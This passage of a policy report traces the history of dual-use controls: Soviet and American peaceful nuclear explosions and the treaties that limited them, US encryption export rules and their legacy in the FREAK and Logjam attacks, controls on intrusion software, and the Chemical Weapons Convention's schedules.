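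The 1963 treaty was one obstacle, as Seaborg had told senators that the United States could not supply digging services unless the parties changed it. The American government had also promised to supply only applications that the test ban allowed and that proved technically and economically feasible, which its own gas wells never did. In 1985 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members noted that nobody had yet demonstrated the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The lack of requests suggests that states without nuclear weapons lost little by giving up nuclear explosives for civilian use. This is weak evidence, however, because no supplier had a proven service to offer, and digging, which had interested several countries, was illegal if debris crossed a border.

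### What the Soviet programme achieved

The Soviet Union carried out several times as many peaceful explosions as the United States. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts the Soviet total at 124 in *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* but warns that sources disagree. Nordyke lists 122 between January 1965 and September 1988, most with yields of 2 to 20 kilotons.

| Purpose | Explosions | Result, according to Nordyke |
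|---|---|---|
| Sending shock waves through the Earth's crust to map it | 39 | Large body of data, still in use |
| Making storage caverns in salt | 25 | Useful to the gas industry, but many caverns leaked |
| Raising oil and gas output | 21 | Oil output up by about 40 to 80 percent in the reported projects |
| Making heavy elements | 13 | Unlikely to compete with reactors |
| Digging reservoirs, a canal and dams | 10 | One lake in use; the canal abandoned |
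| Sealing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four wells sealed |
| Other, including waste disposal and mining | 9 | Mixed; waste disposal worked well |

The most striking success was in sealing runaway gas wells. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan, which burned for almost three years and wasted more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day. Engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the well, roughly 1,500 metres down, and in September 1966 they fired a 30-kiloton nuclear charge in it. The explosion squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later. Soviet teams tried the method four more times. Nordyke records one failure, in the Arctic in 1981, while the World Nuclear Association lists a 1972 shot in Ukraine as unsuccessful. Nordyke also thinks that American crews might have closed the wells with conventional equipment.

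Salt was attractive for storage because a cavity in it can stand open for years. One near Orenburg stayed in industrial use for 18 years. But almost half of the cavities at two sites north of the Caspian Sea failed, mainly because water got in. Water can dissolve the salt that traps radioactivity at the bottom of a cavity and carry the radioactivity to the surface.

### What it contaminated

Most of the explosions stayed underground, but gas escaped at 26 sites, mostly when crews drilled back into the cavities or industry began to use them. The worst accident was Kraton-3, a 1978 explosion in Siberia intended to help map the Earth's crust. The permafrost around the hole melted, and radioactive gas and particles escaped immediately. At an oil field in the Perm region, contamination of the oil and groundwater was still growing when Nordyke wrote.

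The largest explosion, Chagan, had a yield of 140 kilotons and made a lake in Kazakhstan in 1965. About a fifth of its radioactivity reached the air. In the 1990s radiation on the crater's rim was about a hundred times the natural level, according to the World Nuclear Association, and the crater's water had about a hundred times the radioactivity permitted in drinking water. Nordyke reports that the lake still supplied water for cattle.

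Russia now has more than 100 sites that it must restrict and monitor forever because they contain buried radioactive material. The programme was secret, so people living nearby seldom knew about the explosions. Much of the evidence on safety comes from Russia's atomic energy ministry, whose predecessor ran the weapons programme, and Nordyke complains that the ministry has released little hard data. Any estimate of what Soviet civilians would have lost under an earlier ban should subtract the contamination it would have prevented.

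### The Pechora–Kama canal

The most ambitious Soviet plan was a 112-kilometre canal. The level of the Caspian Sea had been falling for decades, and water agencies wanted to send it water from the Pechora, which flows into the Arctic seas, through the Kama and the Volga. Scientists in the programme proposed digging the middle 65 kilometres with nuclear explosives, for a third to a half of the usual cost. According to the American National Security Council study of 1974, the plan would take some 250 explosions of 40 to 600 kilotons each, and the fallout would probably be easy to detect in Japan and China.

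The Soviet government opened talks with Washington on peaceful explosions in the spring of 1969, and its planning agency approved the canal that autumn. Soviet negotiators wanted the parties to the 1963 treaty to allow digging with nuclear explosions as long as radiation abroad stayed below an agreed health limit. The AEC had argued for nearly the same rule in 1964. In the talks, the United States agreed with the Soviet side on methods for predicting fallout and doses but refused to discuss changing the treaty.

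In 1971, Soviet engineers fired three 15-kiloton charges in wet, loose ground on the canal's route, in a test called Taiga. The sides slumped, leaving a trench about 700 metres long and 340 metres wide but only 10 to 15 metres deep. This suggested that nuclear digging would not work along the southern 35 kilometres of the section. Sweden and the United States, among others, detected the radioactivity and protested that the test broke the treaty. Soviet officials kept the canal in their plans for years but had largely abandoned it by the mid-1980s, after academics and other officials objected to the environmental effects of diverting Arctic rivers.

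The treaty made the canal diplomatically awkward, and Nordyke counts it among the reasons the digging programme ended. But detectable debris from the Chagan and Taiga explosions had already spread abroad, and the Soviet Union had faced only protests. Unsuitable ground and domestic opposition would probably have stopped the canal even without the treaty.

### India's explosion

India fired a nuclear device underground in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. It called the test a peaceful experiment to study how explosions fracture rock, and its representatives had earlier told IAEA meetings that they were interested in using explosions to mine copper. Governments around the world rejected the explanation. According to the World Nuclear Association, the test was not part of any civilian programme. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground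 explosions, so India did not need to call the test peaceful to make it legal, but doing so helped its diplomacy.

In July 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their weapons tests and to negotiate separate rules for peaceful explosions. The agreement gave India another argument for its view that peaceful explosions were different from weapons tests. The American study group worried that other countries might disguise weapons tests as excavation experiments.

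In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the distinguishability of peaceful nuclear explosives from weapons was extremely low. Civilian and military devices can differ in size, weight and radioactivity, but Nordyke explains that designing a better civilian device teaches a laboratory how to design better weapons. Observers at the site could not prevent this, because the designers could learn whether a new idea had worked from the size of the explosion or from microscopic particles of debris, even without special instruments. The same evidence would mean little to anyone else.

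Negotiators in the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1962 had looked for a way round the problem. One proposal was to use only a supervised stock of existing devices, which would teach their owners nothing new. But those devices were too radioactive for digging, and engineers still needed to develop cleaner ones. The Soviet side wanted each country to show the other its blueprints and let inspectors look inside the device. The United States accepted this in 1961, although it meant giving away secrets, but the talks ended without a treaty.

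Outsiders also had trouble working out what an explosion was for. The United States at first thought Chagan was a weapons test that had leaked by accident. Russian newspapers later reported that three Soviet explosions of 1969 and 1970, officially experiments in making reservoirs, were really a search for a site to test larger weapons. Nobody has confirmed this, but Nordyke finds it consistent with the history of Soviet testing.

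### The options of 1974

President Ford received the study group's report in September 1974, four months after India's test. The group considered several ways to let digging projects go ahead under the 1963 treaty.

A formal amendment was the only method whose legality dissenting countries could not challenge. It needed the approval of a majority of the 104 parties, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and the consent of the US Senate. The group expected other countries to ask for something in return, such as a commitment to ban all nuclear tests, perhaps by a fixed date. Those countries were also unlikely to agree if the change seemed to benefit only one or two countries.

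The parties could instead have reinterpreted the treaty to allow harmless amounts of debris abroad. The group thought this would contradict the text and allow weapons tests too. The new reading would not bind countries that disagreed with it, and senators might see it as a way to avoid a vote.

Ad hoc exceptions would have required the least negotiation. The United States, the Soviet Union and other important parties would have agreed not to protest particular projects, such as the first phase of the canal, perhaps with international observers present. But each explosion would still have broken the treaty, and any country that had not consented could have renounced it or gone to the International Court of Justice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a footnote calling the idea illegal and not worth serious consideration. Relying on exceptions or a new reading of the treaty while negotiating an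 amendment raised the same legal problems.

Health was a minor part of the case against an exemption. The group estimated that the whole canal would expose people abroad to only a small fraction of the radiation they already received from nature, though it still expected a hostile reaction. It worried more that an exemption would set a precedent for other treaties, help nuclear weapons spread and bring no benefit to the United States, which had no digging projects left. Agreeing would have been a favour to the Soviet Union that did the United States some political harm. The parties never amended the treaty.

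### The limits of 1976

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Soviet negotiators wanted a higher limit for civilian explosions, perhaps 400 to 600 kilotons, so that they could build the canal. American negotiators insisted on the same limit for both. Philip Habib, a senior State Department official, explained at the hearings published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977) that there was "no distinction" between the technology of civilian devices and weapons. With a higher limit for civilian explosions, either country could have tested weapons above 150 kilotons by describing the tests as civilian.

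The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, therefore allowed no single explosion above 150 kilotons. A group of charges fired together could total up to 1,500 kilotons if the other country could check each one. For a group above 150 kilotons, the other country had the right to send observers and place instruments in holes near the charges. Between 100 and 150 kilotons, it could send observers if the two countries agreed to this in consultations. Each government also had to supply detailed information before and after peaceful explosions of any size. The treaty was the first American arms control agreement to provide for on-site observation. Observers could check compliance because the rules limited an explosion's size, which instruments can measure, regardless of its purpose.

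The canal plan only partly met the limits. Soviet planners had talked of firing up to 20 charges at once, with a total yield of 3,000 kilotons. At an average of 150 kilotons, each charge could have met the individual limit, but the total was twice the maximum for a group. The planners would have had to fire two groups of 10, and they could not have used the 600-kiloton charges in the American estimate. The new treaty also left the debris clause of 1963 in force, so most of the digging would still have been illegal.

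Neither country ever set off a group of explosions large enough to require observers. The United States closed Plowshare in 1977. In the late 1980s negotiators tightened the rules, requiring on-site inspection above 35 kilotons and direct measurement of the yield above 50. Both treaties took effect in 1990, after the Soviet Union had stopped its peaceful explosions.

### From limits to a ban

A ban on all tests made the civilian exception harder to defend, because even a small peaceful explosion would give one country weapons knowledge that the others had agreed to forgo. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on such a ban in the late 1970s. The chief Soviet negotiator, Igor Morokhov, informally suggested that the countries could save the exception by using each other's devices, opening their designs to each other, or developing and building the devices together. The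 American delegation paid little attention. On 2 November 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a comprehensive ban lasted.

The talks stalled over other issues, so the suspension never began. According to Nordyke's list, the Soviet Union carried out 66 of its 122 peaceful explosions after Brezhnev's offer. The programme ended when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped weapons tests in 1989 and applied the halt to peaceful explosions too. It had already shrunk from 11 explosions in 1984 to two in 1988, though an earlier halt to testing in 1985 and 1986 makes the trend hard to interpret.

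The halt did block one company that wanted to sell nuclear explosions. Chetek, reportedly set up by scientists from a Soviet weapons laboratory, offered to destroy Russia's chemical weapons with nuclear explosions in tunnels on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It wanted to try the method on 20 tons of weapons in 1992, but it could not get the new Russian government to suspend the moratorium, and it had apparently disappeared by the end of 1993. The method would have cost less than conventional destruction, but a misfire could have released enormous quantities of poison.

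### The treaty of 1996

Talks on a comprehensive ban began again in Geneva in January 1994. The United States, Britain and France wanted the ban to include peaceful explosions, and Russia accepted this. China, which had never shown any interest in using peaceful explosions, demanded an exception for more than two years. On 6 June 1996 it dropped the demand and asked for a later conference to reconsider the question. The negotiating conference could adopt the text only by consensus, and it ended in August without one. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the text by a vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026) from IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons.

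The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. Article VIII keeps a limited form of China's request. It provides for a review conference ten years after the treaty takes effect, and any member may ask the conference to consider allowing underground explosions for peaceful purposes. If the members agree by consensus, they must recommend an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits" from the explosions. Corden (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, considers that condition impossible to meet and the consensus requirement a substantial obstacle.

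The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not taken effect, and cannot until certain named countries ratify it, including the United States and China. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to a Russian foreign ministry statement reported by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *俄外交部：因美国等一些国家立场，《全面禁止核试验条约》生效前景不明* (2026). Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reports that the United States and Russia threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

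The ten years before the Article VIII review have therefore not begun. Until the test ban treaty takes effect, the 1976 treaty governs peaceful explosions by the United States and Russia. Either country could still set off an underground explosion of up to 150 kilotons without breaking a treaty in force, if it gave the required information and no debris crossed a border. Doing so would end its own moratorium and defy the purpose of the test ban treaty, which it has signed.

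## Encryption export rules since the 1970s

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Armies, banks, shops and hospitals all need it. From the 1970s until 2000, the US government used export licences to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad, mainly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign communications. In 1996, when negotiators in Geneva gave up on a civilian exception to the nuclear test ban, the United States still classed the stronger version of a popular web browser as a munition.

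Unlike nuclear excavation, which never had many customers, encryption had millions. Export controls did not stop them from using it, but many got a weaker version, and leftover support for that version was still exposing web traffic in 2015.

### Why the government treated encryption as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, hardly anyone except governments bought encryption equipment. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, put all of it on the US Munitions List on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, criticise the later controls but accept that listing all of it made sense at first.

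Cryptography became public in the 1970s. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher developed at IBM with a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified data. Academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The NSA hoped for legal limits on research and publication like those on nuclear weapons design, but a committee of the American Council on Education proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers. Although the government could not control the research, it could still require licences to export the products.

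Sellers faced stricter rules for items on the Munitions List than for dual-use goods. For munitions, the State Department had no deadline, could refuse a licence on general grounds and could ignore foreign supply of the same product. Courts could not review its decisions. For dual-use goods, the Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and consider foreign supply. A munitions licence also usually named the final customer, whom a software company selling through resellers often did not know.

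Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. This worked badly because a cipher strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message, and the same computer can run it for either purpose. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, encryption had very low distinguishability, meaning its military and civilian uses were very hard to tell apart. By the 1990s it was also becoming highly integrated, meaning widely used in both sectors.

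### How the 40-bit limit worked

In July 1992 the Bush administration agreed with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, to make weak encryption easier to export. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported that the NSA had until then effectively barred American companies from exporting anything that used cryptography, and had blocked even antivirus software. The magazine somewhat overstated the ban, because officials had been approving some products case by case.

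Under the agreement, mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's list if it used one of two ciphers from RSA Data Security with a 40-bit key. The software could not allow users to alter the encryption, and the public key that protected the exchange of secret keys could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than secret ones because mathematicians know faster ways to attack them than trying every possibility. To check a product, the State Department sent the vendor some test data and a key, then compared the vendor's encrypted result with the correct answer.

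A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

- 40 bits: 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2⁵⁶ = 2⁴⁰ × 2¹⁶ = 1.1 trillion × 65,536, or about 72,000 trillion keys

If a cipher has no flaws, an attacker has to try keys one after another, and on average finds the right one about halfway through. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA did this to a Netscape web browser session that had been set as a challenge. The session contained an order sent to Netscape's online shop under an invented name and address. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, Doligez found the key in eight days, after trying a little over half the possibilities.

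In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer. It tested more than 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study Congress had requested. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long, or about 2,700 years.

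The study's committee found no technical basis for the figure of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. Diffie and Landau doubt that it pleased either side. In 1992 a personal computer could crack a 40-bit message in about a month, which made the cipher too weak for personnel records. But even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it, because an interception system must select messages to record within a fraction of a second, and it cannot do this before decrypting them.

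### Why Americans got the weak version too

American law never restricted the encryption that people could buy or use inside the United States. Many Americans got the weaker export version anyway, because companies found it easier to make one product for everybody.

American technology companies made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version with a longer key for American customers cost little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more, and the two had to work with each other. Selling a stronger version at home also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was weaker. Few American buyers asked for strong security, so most companies had little reason to pay for a second version.

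Netscape made two versions. The one sold in shops in the United States and Canada could use 128-bit keys. The downloadable version had to use weak encryption because people abroad could download it too. It was easier to get, so it was far more common even in the United States. Microsoft shipped version 4 of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module. American users could replace it, but the committee expected many would not.

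The committee concluded that the controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold at home. The FBI, which wanted to keep its ability to wiretap, told the committee much the same. But the committee noted that few people used encryption even in countries that did not restrict it much, and attributed this partly to a lack of interest in security. The controls therefore probably caused only part of the weakness.

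One exemption let products made only for banking use encryption of any strength, because the NSA and other agencies wanted the world's payments to be safe. The exemption served the largest group of civilian customers at the time but did not cover the online shops that began to appear a few years later.

Products that only checked a user's identity were also exempt. Yet most sites offering Kerberos, a program for secure logins, removed all its encryption code to avoid breaking the rules, including the code its login checks needed. One company removed the identity checks from its product because it expected licensing trouble.

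Officials also said they routinely let American companies use strong encryption in their own foreign offices. But one technology firm, told its approval would be a formality, was still waiting after more than a year. Burglars broke into another multinational's customer support offices in China and copied papers and computer files. The multinational had struggled to install encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site. An American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, but the State Department held up the export over China's human rights record until a Swiss firm won the contract.

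### Lost sales

The industry's forecasts of lost sales were very large, and the government published no figure of its own.

| Source | Year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | 1992 | Encryption software sales above $5 billion a year within five years |
| Business Software Alliance | 1993 | $6 billion to $9 billion of American revenue at risk |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | 1995 | In 2000, $3 billion to $6 billion at risk in encryption products, and $30 billion to $60 billion in the computer systems sold with them |
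| Commerce Department and NSA | 1995 | No dollar figure; effect on general-purpose software minimal so far |
| National Research Council | 1996 | Affected market of at least a few hundred million dollars a year |

The largest estimate of lost sales came from a group of 13 big technology companies, which counted the whole value of a computer system as lost if the buyer wanted encryption that the seller could not export. That method is accurate only for customers who would refuse to buy the system without that encryption. Most people who buy a spreadsheet want it to do calculations and will accept weak encryption or none. A survey that software publishers cited found only $160 million in known losses for 1993. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100.

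The Commerce Department and the NSA completed their study in July 1995 and released a declassified version the following January. Reinsch (1996), the under secretary of commerce, described their methods to the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*. They questioned American embassies in 31 countries, and the NSA tested 28 foreign encryption products. They also sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies, but only 36 replied. Reinsch concluded that many companies could not or would not put numbers on their losses. The press release reproduced in FAS's *PRD/NSC 48* acknowledged that the controls were slowing the growth of the market, but the study put no dollar value on lost sales (*Encryption rules hurt exporters*, 1996).

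The study found little harm to makers of word processors and databases, because they had almost no foreign competitors and had designed their products to meet the 40-bit limit. It found more harm to firms that sold only security products. They could not weaken the one feature their customers were paying for, so many sold only in the United States. One company told the software publishers that the controls had cost it a third of its revenue.

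According to Reinsch, encryption made up 1 to 3 percent of the software market in the mid-1990s. American packaged software was a $32 billion industry in 1993, so encryption was worth roughly $0.3 billion to $1 billion, far below the $5 billion in the 1992 forecast. The controls held some sales down, but demand was also low inside the United States, where they did not apply.

Nobody can check the forecasts for 2000 directly, because they assumed the limits would stay and the government lifted most of them that January. American companies still dominated the world software market then, which makes a loss of $60 billion a year look implausible. The government's judgment about sales has proved more accurate. Lost sales were the smaller part of the harm, though, because companies that weakened their products kept their customers, who got worse security.

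### The intelligence case for delay

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and did not expect to stop it for ever. They also valued the licensing process, because a company seeking a licence had to show the government how its product worked, and the NSA could influence the design before the product went on sale. Foreign companies had no such obligation, so the agencies would have lost information if customers had switched to foreign suppliers.

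Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the foreign traffic the United States intercepted was still unencrypted, and the committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. Critics cited a count of 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign, but most were separate security programs. Very few foreign companies built encryption into everyday software, and people seldom use protection they must install and run separately. The committee read the brochures of several foreign products and found serious weaknesses. For example, one British product accepted single-character keys.

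The delay was less useful against the most important targets, because major powers designed their own ciphers, which the controls could not affect. The agencies gained mostly against smaller governments, companies and individuals who used whatever encryption came with their software.

How much the agencies learned from this is secret, but 13 of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and many had worked for the government. The committee accepted that the delay had value and still concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. This is probably the best available evidence that the intelligence gains were real but too small to justify the 40-bit limit. The conclusion applies less to the 1970s and 1980s, because the committee expected the gains to shrink and civilians had less use for encryption then.

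### What changed the policy

Software was hard to stop at a border, and the government's attempts to do so produced odd results. In 1993 it opened a criminal investigation of Philip Zimmermann, a programmer whose free email encryption program, PGP, had spread across the internet. MIT Press published the program's code as a book, in type that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not object. It closed the investigation in January 1996 without charges. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked permission to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book and refused the disk. The National Research Council saw some logic in this, since typing in the code takes work and introduces errors, but thought the rules looked ridiculous in such extreme cases.

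Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code for an encryption algorithm he had written electronically, without a licence. He sued in February 1995, arguing that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained speech. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write a program, counts as speech under the First Amendment. Bernstein won at trial level and again, in 1999, before a panel of the appeals court. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government changed the export rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. The case left no binding appeals ruling, but Diffie and Landau believe the government had feared that the Supreme Court would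 strike down controls on published code.

The government had also tried to make strong encryption acceptable by keeping the ability to decrypt it. In 1993 it proposed an 80-bit cipher, used in the Clipper chip, whose keys it would split in two and store with federal agencies, so that investigators could obtain both parts and decrypt a message. The system became a federal standard in 1994 but found few buyers. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to avoid it, because the US government held the keys.

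The next plan, key recovery, would have left the keys with private companies, which would hand them over on a court's authority. Under a rule in the Federal Register (1996), companies that promised to develop such systems could export ordinary 56-bit encryption for two years. That summer, the National Research Council had recommended making 56-bit products easy to export without any such promise. The government dropped the condition in September 1998.

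By then 56-bit keys were no longer enough. The committee had expected that for about ten years only the best-funded organisations would be able to crack DES by trying keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, did it in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Customers wanted 128-bit keys, which needed almost no extra computing power.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. Some State Department licensing staff moved with it, and companies at first doubted that much would change. Several pressures together brought the larger change. Online shopping needed encryption. Programmers around the world were writing open-source software, so governments had no single company to hold responsible. European governments became less willing to follow Washington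 after reports that an American-led network, Echelon, was intercepting commercial communications. The Pentagon also wanted to buy commercial software with good security.

In 1999 a bill to lift most of the controls passed all five House committees that had to consider it. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced new rules on 16 September, before the full House could vote. The timing suggests that Congress determined when the policy changed, though the administration had been loosening the controls for years.

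The rules of 14 January 2000 largely stopped using key length to decide which products could be exported. A company could export a retail product of any strength to most customers after a single review, which the government was supposed to finish within 30 days. Anyone could post source code on the web after notifying the government. The government kept closer control over sales of equipment for large communications networks to foreign governments. In July it removed the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and several other allies.

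The new rule distinguished between buyers rather than ciphers, which made it easier to apply, although officials still had to decide whether a partly state-owned telephone company was a government. It also let the NSA keep what it most wanted, because national communications networks were its main targets. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, advises caution about using encryption as a model for AI policy and, like Gallagher and colleagues, finds physical goods easier to control than non-physical ones. Like encryption software, an AI model's weights can be copied by anyone who has the file.

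### Export-grade encryption in 2015

In the web's security protocol, first called SSL and later TLS, the browser begins each connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. In the 1990s the protocol's designers included weak "export" methods so that American software could connect legally with software abroad. After the rules changed, many server operators left these methods on so that old browsers could still connect.

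In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit export encryption. The first, FREAK, used bugs in browsers. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wifi hotspot, altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for export encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, and the faulty browser accepted it although it had never asked for one. The attacker then had to break that key, which by 2015 took about four days on a single powerful server. Some common server software created one key when it started and reused it for every visitor, so breaking that key could expose a long series of connections.

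Logjam, the second attack, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself and targeted a different way of agreeing on keys, called Diffie-Hellman. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that most of the work in breaking such an exchange depends only on a large prime number that the server uses, and that more than 92 percent of the servers offering the export version used one of two primes. After a week of computing on each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

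| Servers, early March 2015 | Open to FREAK | Accepting Logjam's export mode |
|---|---|---|
| Secure sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
| All servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 4.9% |

A few companies may explain much of the gap between the shares for trusted certificates. Green (2015), in *Attack of the week*, wrote that most of the sites open to FREAK appeared to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which run servers for many other websites. These companies could fix many sites at once, and the FREAK figure soon fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent. For Logjam, the 4.9 percent of trusted servers in the table that accepted the export mode is still about 700,000 servers, though Adrian and colleagues put the share that an attacker could exploit at 3.4 percent.

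These shares measure exposure, not the number of people attacked. The export rules were also not the only cause. Browser programmers made the mistakes behind FREAK, the protocol's designers made the one behind Logjam, and operators had fifteen years to switch off the old methods. But without the 512-bit limit, the methods would not have been there to exploit. No estimate of lost sales in the 1990s included this exposure, which affected website operators and visitors worldwide, many of whom had never bought an American export product.

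### The rule on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 countries that agree on common lists of controlled exports, added a new kind of software to those lists. European companies had been selling governments tools to break into the phones and computers of their citizens, including dissidents. The new controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate "intrusion software", the group's term for code that gets into a device, and the technology for developing such code, but not the code itself.

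Security researchers use much of the same technology. To get a flaw repaired, they have to show the manufacturer, which may be in another country, how an attacker could exploit it. BIS proposed a broad American version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Companies that test their clients' defences by breaking in feared that they would need a licence for every foreign client. Google said it might need thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws with colleagues in many countries every day. Researchers also objected that a licence would cause most harm when criminals were already using a flaw, because quick reporting matters most then.

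The objections were predictions, and the American proposal never took effect, but there was some evidence from Japan. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that it had sponsored, citing the difficulty of complying with the rules there. The contest paid researchers for finding flaws that phone makers could then repair. Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal suggests that the rules deterred some useful work even where no official had refused a licence.

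The United States renegotiated the controls on intrusion software with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack, and narrowed the control on software. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the American rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. A licence exception covers most legitimate security work, with tighter conditions for some government buyers and for countries of concern. Unlike the earlier 40-bit limit on encryption keys, the final rule depends on what the exporter is doing and for whom. Security researchers got these changes before the rule took effect in the United States, while software companies spent most of the 1990s asking for looser encryption limits.

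### What exporters still have to do

Encryption remains on the Commerce Department's control list. Most encryption products leave the country under a licence exception called ENC, which the department last simplified substantially in March 2021. The maker of an ordinary mass-market product classifies it and ships it without asking permission, and often without filing a report. Developers can publish open-source code without notifying anyone if it uses standard cryptography.

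Stricter rules apply to makers of powerful network equipment, specialised code-breaking tools and products with non-standard ciphers, who must submit technical details to BIS and usually wait 30 days. Some must also report sales twice a year, and they need a licence to sell certain products to governments outside a list of friendly countries. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

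The control list still uses thresholds from the 1990s. In general, encryption falls under the stricter entry if its secret key is longer than 56 bits or its RSA public key is longer than 512 bits. Almost every secure product now on sale exceeds both, so exporters depend on the exceptions.

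## Chemical weapons controls and civilian chemistry since 1985

By 2000 American officials judged encryption exports mainly by who would receive them rather than by how strong the cipher was. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, goes further in the same direction by banning the use of chemistry for weapons while leaving almost every chemical legal for other purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, inspects chemical plants in the convention's 193 member states. An older set of controls comes from the Australia Group, an informal club of exporting countries that has coordinated since 1985 which chemicals and equipment its members will sell only under licence.

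Most civilian chemistry has continued under both sets of rules. The best-documented loss involved a few milligrams of a shellfish poison, and the Convention's members took two and a half years to fix part of the problem.

### A ban on purposes

Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics and pesticides. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention defined chemical weapons by intention, because a ban on poisons by name would have shut those factories and missed any poison not yet invented. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) are chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds only the kinds and amounts that this purpose requires. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.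 Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

The condition about quantities gives inspectors something to check, since they cannot observe intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks can explain why it holds a gram of nerve agent but would struggle to explain a tonne.

A proposal that Australia (2019) presented to the OPCW's council shows how the criterion spares civilian users. Australia, Switzerland, the United States and 20 other countries wanted members to agree that spraying people with chemicals that act on the central nervous system is not a permitted form of law enforcement. Many of these chemicals are anaesthetics or painkillers, so a ban on the substances themselves would have affected operating theatres. Australia stressed that it wanted no extra restrictions on companies that make the chemicals for medical use. The members adopted the proposal in 2021.

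### The three schedules

The Convention also has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that governments must report, limit and open to inspection. The schedules do not determine what is illegal. Negotiators sorted the chemicals by toxicity, history of use in war and commercial usefulness, according to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
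|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | Little or none | Moderate | Large |
| Examples | Sarin, mustard gas, saxitoxin | Thiodiglycol | Phosgene, chloropicrin |
| A site must declare its work above | 100 grams a year, for research or medicine | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes a year |
| The OPCW may inspect above | The same level | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
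| Exports to non-members | Banned | Banned since 29 April 2000 | Allowed with a certificate of end use |

Inspectors can also visit plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals. Members can change the lists, and in November 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2020) lists four new classes. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal under the general purpose criterion, so the change mainly extended the reporting rules and quantity limits to laboratories that handle these agents.

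### What an ink maker has to do

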